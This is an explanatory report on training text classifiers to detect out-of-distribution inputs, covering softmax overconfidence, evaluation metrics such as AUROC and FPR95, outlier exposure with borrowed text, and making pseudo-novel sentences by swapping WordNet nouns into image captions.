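# Training text models to detect unfamiliar inputs with pseudo-novel examples made from normal data

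## The detection task and how success is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the data the model learned from. *Semantic Novelty Detection in Natural Language Descriptions* (Ma, Politowicz and colleagues, 2021) introduces a hard version of the task, in which a model learns only from descriptions of ordinary scenes and must then flag descriptions of odd ones. The paper illustrates this with "A person walks a dog in the park", which is ordinary, and "A man is walking a chicken in the park", which is odd even though the two sentences share a topic, a setting and most of their words.

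Customer service assistants face the same problem. A bank's assistant sorts each message into one of a fixed list of requests, or intents, such as checking a balance or moving money. If a customer types "how are my sports teams doing", the assistant should reply that it cannot help. If it classifies the message as a balance request instead, the customer gets an irrelevant answer. The example comes from CLINC150, a dataset of 150 intents plus requests that fit none of them. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built it to test such assistants and described it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*.

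Inputs like those a model was trained on are called in-distribution, or normal. One way to teach a model to distinguish normal inputs from unfamiliar ones is to make unfamiliar examples by altering normal ones, such as by replacing "dog" with "chicken" in a sentence, and to train on both. Researchers call the altered examples pseudo-OOD (out-of-distribution) samples, surrogate outliers or synthetic proxies. This report uses "pseudo-novel examples" for all of them.

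### Why every input gets a label

A classifier with $K$ labels computes one number per label, the logit $z_k$, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\exp(z_1) + \dots + \exp(z_K)}$$

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so some label always gets the highest probability. The classifier has no output for "none of these" unless the developer adds one. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, split the CLINC150 intents into two halves of 75 and trained RoBERTa, a widely used text encoder, on one half. It correctly labelled 96.8% of test queries from that half and 0% from the other. Better training could not have improved the second result, because the output layer had no slot for the new labels.

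A wrong label would do less harm if it came with a low probability, but often it doesn't. Part of the reason is the exponential. With three labels and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the top label gets 79%; raise the 2 to a 4 and it gets 96%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this is close to unavoidable for networks that compute piecewise linear functions. Far enough out along a straight line, the gaps between logits generally grow in proportion to the distance, and the softmax saturates. (Modern language models are not exactly of this type, so the result doesn't carry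 over to them directly.)

The other part of the reason is that a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a model trained to separate cats from dogs can confidently classify an airplane as one of them if it happens to share some of those features. In their language example, BART, a pretrained language model, had learned from the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, with 96.3% accuracy. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs, scores based on the model's confidence also accepted more than 92% of inputs from QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and more than 95% from SNLI. The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure because SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model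 may well be both confident and correct on it.

Models that write text instead of choosing labels can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cites a summariser trained on BBC articles that often produced only "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

### Kinds of unfamiliar text

The SNLI case shows why the type of shift matters. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) assume that the representation of a text $x$ splits into semantic features $\phi_s$, which vary with the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not. A semantic shift changes $\phi_s$, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, a class absent from its training data. A background shift changes $\phi_b$, as when a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews is applied to GoodReads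 book reviews, where "beautifully" still signals praise but "book" replaces "movie".

The split also predicts what a classifier's confidence can detect. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(y)$$

and since the background does not depend on the label, $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every label and cancels out. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore carries no information about background. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. One of the sentiment classifiers that Arora and his co-authors trained on film reviews was slightly more accurate on Yelp's reviews of businesses (94.4% against 93.8%), and a detector that rejected those reviews would have thrown away good answers. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, take semantic shift as their main concern, and the chicken in the park is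 a semantic shift of a very fine sort: the topic stays put and only the asserted fact is strange.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines near-OOD inputs as coming from the same domain as the training data but from different classes, and far-OOD inputs as coming from a different domain. For example, "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD for a classifier of bank-transfer requests, and "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD for a classifier of film reviews. Far-OOD inputs are much easier to detect. LLaMA models of every size tested, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, separated far-OOD text almost perfectly without any fine-tuning, while only the largest did satisfactorily on near-OOD text.

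The boundary between near- and far-OOD is partly the experimenter's choice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) counts film reviews as near-OOD for a classifier of toxic online comments, which is a very loose reading of "same domain". *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for building text classifiers, uses four levels instead of two: unseen classes from the same category, unseen classes from other categories of the same dataset, text from another dataset, and gibberish.

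Settings also differ in how many labels the normal data have. In the multi-class setting there are several, and the system must classify normal inputs correctly as well as flag the rest. In the one-class setting every training example has the single label "normal", as with the scene descriptions. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the one-class setting as the extreme case $K = 1$ and note that it can be solved trivially by calling everything normal. With one label, the softmax equals $\exp(z)/\exp(z) = 1$ for every input, so it cannot measure uncertainty. Training needs a second class to contrast with the normal data, and pseudo-novel examples can provide it.

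### Scores

A detector gives each input a numerical OOD score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. (Here, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input; many papers use the opposite sign.) The simplest score is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely label, so a less confident classifier gives a higher score. A second kind of score measures distance. The model turns a text into a vector $z$, and the developer computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors for the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance, $(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$, measures how far the new vector lies from the mean, relative to the training data's spread in each direction. If there are several classes, the score is the distance to the nearest class mean. A third kind uses a language model fine-tuned on normal text,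 which assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. A low average log-probability marks the text as unfamiliar, and averaging keeps long texts from looking improbable just because of their length. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) tests a refinement that uses the ratio between the text's likelihoods under the fine-tuned model and the original one.

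None of these directly measures novelty. Low confidence means the model is unsure which known label fits, which also happens with normal but ambiguous requests. Distance depends on features the model learned for another purpose. Likelihood is high for text that is easy to predict, and Arora and colleagues found that repetition alone can make a language model rate a strange text as probable.

### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

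The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Suppose three normal inputs score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three OOD inputs score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.70. The OOD inputs at 0.30 and 0.35 each score higher than two of the normal inputs, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than all three. The detector ranks seven of the nine pairs of an OOD and a normal input correctly, so its AUROC is about 78%. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% means that some threshold separates the normal and OOD inputs without error.

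AUROC depends only on how the scores rank inputs. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% still reached an AUROC of 90% at telling noise from digits, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. The ranking can also be backwards. When Abbas and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to a classifier of toxic comments, maximum softmax probability scored 41%, below the 50% expected from chance, because the classifier tended to be more confident about the mathematics than about the comments. Which score works better can also depend on which of the two kinds of shift is tested. On news topics left out of training, Arora and colleagues measured 79% for maximum softmax probability and 60% for language-model likelihood. With short film reviews as normal data and Yelp reviews as OOD, the figures were 58% and 99%.

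AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, sets the threshold so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive group, then reports the error rate on the other group. FPR90 does the same at 90%. Papers differ on which group counts as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses OOD inputs, so its figure (FPR90 for text, FPR95 for images) is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches that percentage of OOD inputs. Abbas and colleagues use normal inputs, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs.

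The two conventions give different results on the six scores above. With three inputs in each group, 95% has to mean all three. To catch every OOD input, the threshold must be 0.30, which also flags the normal input at 0.40, so the first convention gives an FPR of 33%. To accept every normal input, the threshold must be just above 0.40, which misses the OOD inputs at 0.30 and 0.35, so the second convention gives 67% for the same detector and data. FPR figures from papers that use different conventions are therefore not comparable, even where the name and the percentage match. Arora and colleagues use the first convention (they call the measure FAR95), while the Lang survey and Liu and colleagues use the second. AUROC is the same under both conventions, since swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

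Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 messages are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate on the rest will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Hendrycks and colleagues used test sets with one OOD input for every five normal ones, a far higher proportion than many services would see.

### The missing examples

Much of the difficulty comes from a lack of data. Arora and colleagues also trained a crude detector, a logistic regression on word counts, with access to the real OOD texts. It reached an AUROC above 96% on 13 of their 14 pairs of datasets and 72% on the other, which tested unseen news topics. Developers do not normally have that access. New requests vary widely, and Lang and colleagues warn that a small sample of them can bias a detector towards the few kinds it contains. Collecting the sample is also difficult.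 When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for queries outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of the results were outside them.

Training on collected out-of-scope queries had limited success. With 100 of them as a 151st class, the encoder BERT labelled 96.9% of normal queries correctly but detected only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With 250, it detected 59.2%. In 2026, Rodrigues and Vas got 58.1% with RoBERTa. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model, giving it only the list of intents and the option of answering "out of scope". It detected 85.6% but took a median of 981 milliseconds per query, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. This difference in speed is one reason to keep improving small trained classifiers.

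Made-up examples get around the shortage of real unfamiliar ones, but they have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive later. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines as normal classes, and used pictures of cups and skyscrapers to represent everything else. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as foreign but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more similar to the normal classes.

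Lang and colleagues sort detection methods by whether they use real OOD examples, only normal data with class labels, or only normal data without labels. They place methods that make substitute OOD examples among those for labelled normal data, and distinguish four ways of making them. Phrase distortion replaces or masks some of the words in a normal sentence. Feature mixup blends the internal representations of two normal texts from different classes, so that the result belongs to neither. Latent generation trains a generative model to produce examples, often in regions where normal data are sparse. Open-domain sampling takes sentences from other corpora. It is the usual source for outlier exposure, which trains a model to respond differently, usually with low confidence, to a supplied set of outliers. The scheme is a little narrow, since the chicken sentences require phrase distortion on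 data without class labels. It also predates prompting a large language model to write the unfamiliar examples, which the survey mentions only as a future possibility.

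## Outlier exposure with text borrowed from other sources

The easiest way to get text unlike the training data is to use existing text, such as Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues built outlier exposure on this idea in 2018, using large borrowed collections of text or images. They assumed that a developer cannot know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so they kept the borrowed outliers separate from the out-of-distribution data in their tests. They hoped that a model trained to distinguish its normal data from one large, varied collection would learn cues that also work on collections it has never seen.

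### The objective

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the model's ordinary training loss. For a classifier that gives label $k$ the probability $f_k(x)$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\right]$$

The left-hand term is the usual loss on normal examples $x$ with correct label $y$. The right-hand term applies to the borrowed outliers $x'$. It is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives each of the $K$ classes the probability $1/K$, and the classifier's output:

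$$H(\mathcal{U}; f(x')) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')$$

The loss on an outlier $x'$ is smallest, at $\log K$, when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ classes. With three classes the minimum is about 1.10. A classifier with logits of 2, 0 and 0 gives its top class a probability of 79% and has a loss of 1.57, while one with logits of 4, 0 and 0 has a loss of 2.70. The derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $f_k(x') - 1/K$, so gradient descent lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above $1/K$ and raises the logit of any class below it. The detector can still use the maximum softmax probability, but the classifier is now trained to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

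The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and his co-authors used 1.0 for text and 0.5 for images. They chose these values early, using separate validation outliers, and looked for values that had a negligible effect on classification accuracy. Some earlier methods had tuned their settings for each kind of OOD test data, which uses information about the test data that a detector should not have.

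The uniform target is useless in the one-class setting, where every input already gets a probability of 1. Models that estimate the probability density of their inputs don't need labels, though, and for these the paper proposes a margin ranking loss. If $\text{nll}(x)$ is the negative log-likelihood of an input, the loss for a normal example and an outlier is

$$\max\{0,\; m + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

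The loss falls to zero once the model rates the outlier as less likely than the normal example by at least the margin $m$. The paper tested this loss on images, with $m$ equal to the number of pixels. A density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, generally rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs, for an AUROC of 15.8%. Outlier exposure raised that to 75.8%. For language models, the paper instead used a uniform target over the possible next tokens.

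### The text results of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a text classifier on each of three datasets: 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics), TREC (questions of 50 types) and SST (positive and negative film reviews). The classifiers were small recurrent networks (two-layer GRUs), which read a text one word at a time. After five passes through the normal data, they fine-tuned each network for two more passes with outliers from WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They treated each sentence as one outlier and filtered out low-quality sentences. The OOD test data came from ten other sources, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and weblogs. FPR90 here measures how often normal inputs are wrongly flagged, so lower is better.

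| Normal data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR90 before | FPR90 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These gains are large for a procedure that takes little extra work, and they did not depend much on using Wikipedia. The SST classifier reached 90.1% with books from Project Gutenberg as outliers, compared with 89.3% with Wikipedia. Filtering the outliers to look more like the normal data did matter, because otherwise the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues.

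The language models were trained on Penn Treebank, a standard corpus for language modelling, and tested on detecting passages from the English Web Treebank, which collects emails, weblogs and other web text. The OOD score was the average number of bits the model needed per word or per character. Fine-tuning on WikiText-2 raised the word-level model's AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2% and cut its FPR90 from 48.5% to 1.0%. The character-level model improved less, with AUROC rising from 77.5% to 86.3% and FPR90 falling from 99.0% to 89.4%. A threshold that caught 90% of the web text would therefore still have flagged about nine in ten normal passages.

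The baseline detectors in these experiments were weak by later standards. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared film-review classifiers that had not been trained on outliers. Models without pretraining, including recurrent ones, were often close to chance at detecting OOD text. At the threshold that caught 95% of the OOD posts from 20 Newsgroups, they also flagged nearly all normal reviews. Pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa always beat chance, but they did not separate normal from OOD text cleanly. Pretraining therefore already provides some of the improvement that outlier exposure gave the small networks of 2018, so the size of those earlier gains is a poor guide to what the method would add today.

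One of the SST detector's ten OOD test sets was IMDB, which also consists of positive and negative film reviews, only longer ones. Exposure to Wikipedia raised the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart from 54.3% to 85.9%. This counts as a success on the benchmark, but the detector may have learned to reject many reviews that a sentiment classifier would have labelled correctly. Li and colleagues studied this kind of problem in images by training two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with outlier exposure and one without, and testing both on pictures that had changed in appearance but still belonged to the known classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on those pictures by more than 10%, even though it improved detection on most of their benchmarks with new classes.

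### Outlier exposure with confidence control

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the borrowed outliers and changed the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\Big(A_{\text{tr}} - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max_k f_k(x)\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{1}{K} - f_k(x')\Big|$$

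Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $A_{\text{tr}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on its training data. The $\lambda_1$ term pulls average confidence on normal inputs towards that accuracy, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time should be about 95% confident on average. Since $A_{\text{tr}}$ has to be known first, training starts with the classification loss alone and adds the other terms afterwards.

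The $\lambda_2$ term replaces the cross-entropy on outliers with the summed absolute distance from the uniform distribution. An earlier version of the loss lowered only the largest probability. With three classes, training could lower the second class from the largest probability towards 1/3 while the first or third rose to become the largest. The next round would then have to lower that one. Summing over all the classes moves every probability towards $1/K$ at once.

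With the same GRUs and normal data, and WikiText-2 again as the outliers, AUROC rose from 97.7% to 99.2% on 20 Newsgroups and from 89.3% to 93.8% on SST. On TREC it stayed at 99.3%, which left almost no room to improve. FPR90 fell from 4.9% to 0.6% on 20 Newsgroups and from 27.3% to 17.9% on SST. The SST averages are slightly uncertain because the paper lists identical figures for reviews and weblogs on all three measures, which is probably a copying error.

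Papadopoulos and colleagues tested each term's contribution only on images. On CIFAR-10, the outlier term alone lowered classification accuracy from 94.7% to 92.7%, and adding the confidence term raised it to 93.9%. So a better loss can use the same borrowed data more effectively and recover some of the lost accuracy, though it can't add information that the data lack.

### Real outliers against synthetic ones

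In the 2018 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also argue against making outliers artificially. When they added noise to normal images and used the results as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They concluded that real, diverse data are enough, contrary to the earlier assumption that a detector needs synthetic examples or real ones carefully chosen to lie close to the normal data.

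They also tested a stronger alternative, an existing method that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. The method trains the GAN to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further fine-tuning on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, AUROC rose from 67.2% to 69.3% and then to 77.9%.

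This is good evidence that real images added something the GAN images lacked. But the best network had trained on both, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two. The GAN method also ran at its default settings with one model for all the test sets, whereas its creators had tuned a model for each test set.

More importantly, the paper did not run the comparison on text, because the GANs of the time could not generate it reliably. The failure of pixel noise also does not obviously carry over to text. Noise leaves a statistical trace across a whole image, but replacing "dog" with "chicken" leaves a fluent sentence that is odd only in its meaning. The 2018 result therefore does not settle whether synthetic outliers can work for text.

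In a later comparison on text, Abbas and colleagues trained detectors either on outliers written by a large language model or on real examples from the same dataset as the OOD test inputs. With online comments, both toxic and non-toxic, as normal data and school mathematics as OOD, both detectors reached an AUROC of 100%. The detectors trained on real examples did better when the OOD inputs were close to the normal ones. With conversations about non-violent unethical behaviour as normal data and conversations about other kinds of harm as OOD, they scored 94.5% and 86.4% on two test sets, while the detectors trained on synthetic outliers scored 84.6% and 74.4%. The experiment did not include a borrowed corpus, whose text is real but comes from a different source than the OOD test inputs, so it does not show how borrowed text compares with synthetic outliers.

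### New classes in a familiar domain

None of the ten OOD sources in the 2018 text experiments consisted of new classes from the normal dataset. The image experiments included such cases, with mixed results. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, outlier exposure raised average AUROC over eight OOD test sets from 66.5% to 90.6%, but only from 61.5% to 63.1% on pictures of 69 other kinds of scene. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on the classes of CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. But for a classifier of 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it rose from 72.8% to 97.9% on 800 other ImageNet classes. This classifier's outliers came from thousands of further ImageNet classes, so they were the same kind of picture as the new classes, which may explain the difference.

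Text from another source is a weak stand-in for a new class because it differs from the training data in background features as well as semantic ones. A Wikipedia sentence, for example, has a different subject from a TREC question, but it also has no question word or question mark. The classifier can satisfy the outlier loss by learning this difference in form, which is easier to learn than the difference in subject. A question of a new type has the same form as the training questions and differs only in what it asks, so learning to recognise encyclopedia prose does not help a detector flag it.

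Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, tested this on text. They removed one or more classes from each of four datasets, trained BERT classifiers on the rest, and measured how well the classifiers' confidence separated the missing classes from the known ones. The datasets were TREC-10 (questions), AGNews (news stories), Emotion (tweets sorted by feeling) and TACRED (sentences sorted by the relation between two entities). The last column shows results for outlier exposure with real examples of the missing classes.

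| Dataset | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, WikiText outliers | AUROC, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 76.6% | 85.0% | 99.1% |
| AGNews | 76.4% | 78.3% | 98.8% |
| Emotion | 85.0% | 88.8% | 99.7% |
| TACRED | 46.3% | 46.2% | 89.0% |
| Average | 71.1% | 74.6% | 96.7% |

Borrowed text helped a little on three datasets and not at all on TACRED, where the classifiers were more confident about unknown relations than known ones. The last two columns used the same loss function, so the 22-point gap between their averages comes from the examples. Developers could not achieve the results in the last column in practice, because they require examples of classes that nobody has seen yet, but the column gives an idea of how much detection could improve with better outliers.

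Xu and colleagues want outliers to be plausible, meaning that they look like the training data on the surface, and semantically novel, meaning that they come from new classes. Text from a separate dataset is not plausible in this sense, but a sentence borrowed from Wikipedia is very unlikely to be a normal example by accident. A plausible made-up sentence sometimes is one, and training on it as an outlier can harm the classifier.

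Borrowed corpora are still used where the shift is broader. Hofmann and colleagues used web text from the C4 corpus as outliers for a news summariser and ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages, for an English–French translation model. For the summariser, detection improved as they increased the number of outliers to 10,000. They warn that the choice of outliers determines the shape of the boundary between normal and OOD inputs, so a badly matched collection can put the boundary in the wrong place. A large, diverse collection may also not exist, for instance when the source language of a translation system is not widely spoken.

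Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) similarly object, in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, that external outliers take work to collect, that it is hard to know which subset to use, and that a model can reject very distant ones without learning much. They want outliers that lie outside the normal data but close to it. Altering normal sentences is an obvious way to make these, since an altered sentence can keep the length, style and most of the vocabulary of the original while its meaning changes.

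## Swapping misfitting entities into normal sentences

Ma and colleagues made outliers of this kind in 2021 by replacing one noun at a time in captions of ordinary photographs. The new noun is meant to be a misfit entity, one whose meaning does not suit the rest of the sentence. Their detector for odd scenes, GAT-MA, trains on the original captions as one class and the altered captions as the other.

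### Making the swap

In the caption "a man is driving a car", a dependency parser, a program that identifies how words in a sentence depend on each other, links "man" to "driving" as its subject and "car" as its object. Ma and colleagues call "driving" the target verb and allow replacements only for nouns one link away from it, here "man" and "car". If the generator picks "man", it draws a random noun from WordNet, a database that groups some 160,000 English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the nouns in a tree of categories. The noun's similarity to "man" must be below 0.9. If it draws "dog", the new sentence is "a dog is driving a car", the paper's own example.

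The rule about links ensures that the oddness involves an action. Ma and colleagues wanted the detector to learn what an entity can do, what others can do to it, and how entities interact, all of which depend on the verb. In a caption about a monkey with a white beard driving a car, "beard" is linked to "monkey", not "driving", so the generator doesn't swap it. A caption with several verbs gives several training examples, each with a different target verb and the nouns closest to it.

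In every epoch (pass through the training data), the generator makes one new altered sentence per caption. With 202,681 captions and five epochs, the detector sees about a million altered sentences and rarely sees the same one twice, so it can't simply memorise them. It can still learn any regularity in how the generator chooses nouns, because the way it chooses them never changes.

### Wu-Palmer similarity

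The similarity measure comes from machine translation. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* (1994), devised it to help choose among the many Chinese verbs that can translate an English verb such as "break". It compares two concepts by their places in a tree of categories:

$$\text{sim}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{2N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + 2N_3}$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of steps from each concept up to the lowest category that contains both, and $N_3$ is the number of levels from that category to the root of the tree, including both. The documentation of Wn, a WordNet programming library, describes this way of counting. The result is close to 1 when the two concepts are just below a very specific category and close to 0 when only the most general categories contain both.

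The lowest category shared by "dog" and "cat" is "carnivore". Both are two steps below it, "dog" through "canine" and "cat" through "feline". NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, the documentation of another library, lists the categories above "dog". Twelve of them run from "carnivore" to the root: carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, living thing, whole, object, physical entity and entity. The similarity is therefore $24/(2+2+24) = 24/28$, or 0.857, which matches NLTK's value.

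"Dog" and "cookbook" share only the four most general of these categories, from "whole" upwards. WordNet also lists dogs under "domestic animal", which gives a shorter route. "Dog" is five steps below "whole" by that route, and "cookbook" is eight. The similarity is $8/(5+8+8) = 8/21$, or 0.381, which matches the figure in the programming manual *Python 3 Text Processing with NLTK 3 Cookbook*.

Wu-Palmer similarity measures likeness fairly well. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) gives a correlation of about 0.80 between it and people's own ratings. But a misfit entity has to be unsuited to the verb, not just unlike the noun it replaces, and very different things can suit the same verb. In *SimLex 999* on Hugging Face, a set of human similarity ratings from 0 to 10, dog and cat get only 1.75, yet either can plausibly sleep on a sofa.

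### What a threshold of 0.9 lets through

Some pairs of nouns show that a threshold of 0.9 is lenient. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of systems that answer questions about pictures, gives the value for dog and puppy. *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) gives the values for household objects. The value for man and woman follows from the formula.

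| Pair | Similarity | Can one replace the other? |
|---|---|---|
| dog, puppy | 0.97 | no |
| curtain, blinds | 0.94 | no |
| carton, box | 0.94 | no |
| cookbook, instruction book | 0.92 | no |
| man, woman | 0.89 | yes |
| dog, cat | 0.86 | yes |
| stove, fire extinguisher | 0.82 | yes |
| dog, cookbook | 0.38 | yes |

Earlier papers had used 0.9 as a test for near-synonyms. Malinowski and Fritz, deciding when a system's answer was close enough to the correct one to earn full credit, found that precise answers required a similarity of around 0.9. They cut the credit for anything lower to a tenth of its similarity score. *Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) borrowed the value to keep rewordings of the right answer out of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. A score below 0.9 is decent evidence that two nouns do not mean the same thing. Ma and colleagues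 describe such a noun as "semantically distant" and conclude that it must be a misfit, but this doesn't follow from a difference in meaning.

The threshold is also stricter in some parts of WordNet than in others. Two nouns directly below the same category score $N_3/(N_3+1)$, which is under 0.9 whenever the category is fewer than nine levels from the root. The tree is deep where it covers books, so "cookbook" and "instruction book", which meet at level 11, cannot replace each other. It is shallow where it covers people. "Person" is at level seven, so two kinds of people with no more specific category in common score at most 14/16, or 0.875. NLTK lists "chef" and "policeman" as such a pair. The generator can therefore turn "a policeman is driving a car" into "a chef is driving a car" and use the second sentence as an example of novelty. It can also replace "man" with "woman", since the two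 meet at "adult", on level eight. (Some software counts the levels differently and gives man and woman a lower similarity, which the threshold admits too.)

The paper does not report how many swaps leave a normal sentence. A random draw will seldom pick "woman", but WordNet contains thousands of kinds of people, and most of them can drive, walk and eat. Since many captions describe people, a noticeable share of the supposedly novel sentences must be ordinary. Most other draws are distant nouns, such as chemicals, plants and abstract ideas, and give sentences like "a cookbook is driving a car", which are correct but very easy examples of novelty. The threshold does little about either problem because it excludes only a small neighbourhood around each noun.

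Ma and colleagues say they set the threshold empirically, but neither the paper nor its appendices report a result for any other value. Readers therefore can't tell from the experiments whether a stricter threshold would have produced better examples or just easier ones.

Drawing nouns at random from WordNet can also make the altered sentences too easy to spot, because many of those nouns are uncommon, while the nouns in photo captions are mostly everyday words. A detector could separate a large share of the altered sentences from the originals by noticing an uncommon noun, without considering whether it suits the verb. Chao and colleagues found that models readily use clues like this in Visual7W, a dataset of questions about pictures, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, all written by people. A small neural network that saw only the answers, without the picture or question,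 chose correctly 52.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A rule that only counted how often each answer had been right or wrong in the training data reached 48.7%.

Their remedy was to draw the wrong answers from the right answers to other questions, which makes it harder to tell from a phrase alone whether it is the right answer. The equivalent for GAT-MA would be to take replacement nouns from other captions. The generator doesn't do this, and the paper doesn't compare the two ways of choosing nouns.

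### The graph scorer and the margin loss

GAT-MA scores a sentence by its parse. Each word starts with a vector from BERT, and a graph attention network then updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a word's new vector is a weighted combination of the vectors of the words it has links to, with weights that the network computes from the words themselves. Information travels one link per layer, and five layers worked best. In the caption about the bearded monkey, "monkey" and "driving" are nine words apart in the sentence but only one link apart in the parse, so a single layer connects them. After the last layer, the network converts the vector of the target verb into one number, $S(d)$, which should be high for normal sentences. (This is the opposite of the usual OOD score.)

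The full version also adds vectors for a noun's hypernyms, the broader categories above it in WordNet. "Golden retriever" gets vectors for "dog", "carnivore", "mammal" and so on, so what the network learns about one breed can carry over to others. Ma and colleagues left out 24 categories they considered too general, such as "object" and "entity". They always used the first sense WordNet lists for a noun, because the programs they tried for identifying the right sense did worse.

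Training uses a max-margin ranking loss, which compares each normal caption $d$ with its own altered version $d'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{d} \max\{0,\; 1 + S(d') - S(d)\}$$

This loss has the same form as the margin loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for density models, with a margin of 1. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered version 0.4, the gap is 1.6 and the loss is zero. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the loss is 0.5. If the scores are reversed, at 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 1.5. While the loss is above zero, training raises the original's score and lowers the altered version's, and the gradient on each score has a constant size. Once the gap reaches 1, the pair no longer affects training.

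The loss depends only on the gap between the two sentences' scores, and the sentences are identical except for the swapped noun. Recognising a topic, setting or style would shift both scores equally, so the network can reduce the loss only by responding to the noun that changed. This suits the task, although the loss does not distinguish a noun that clashes with its verb from one that is merely rare.

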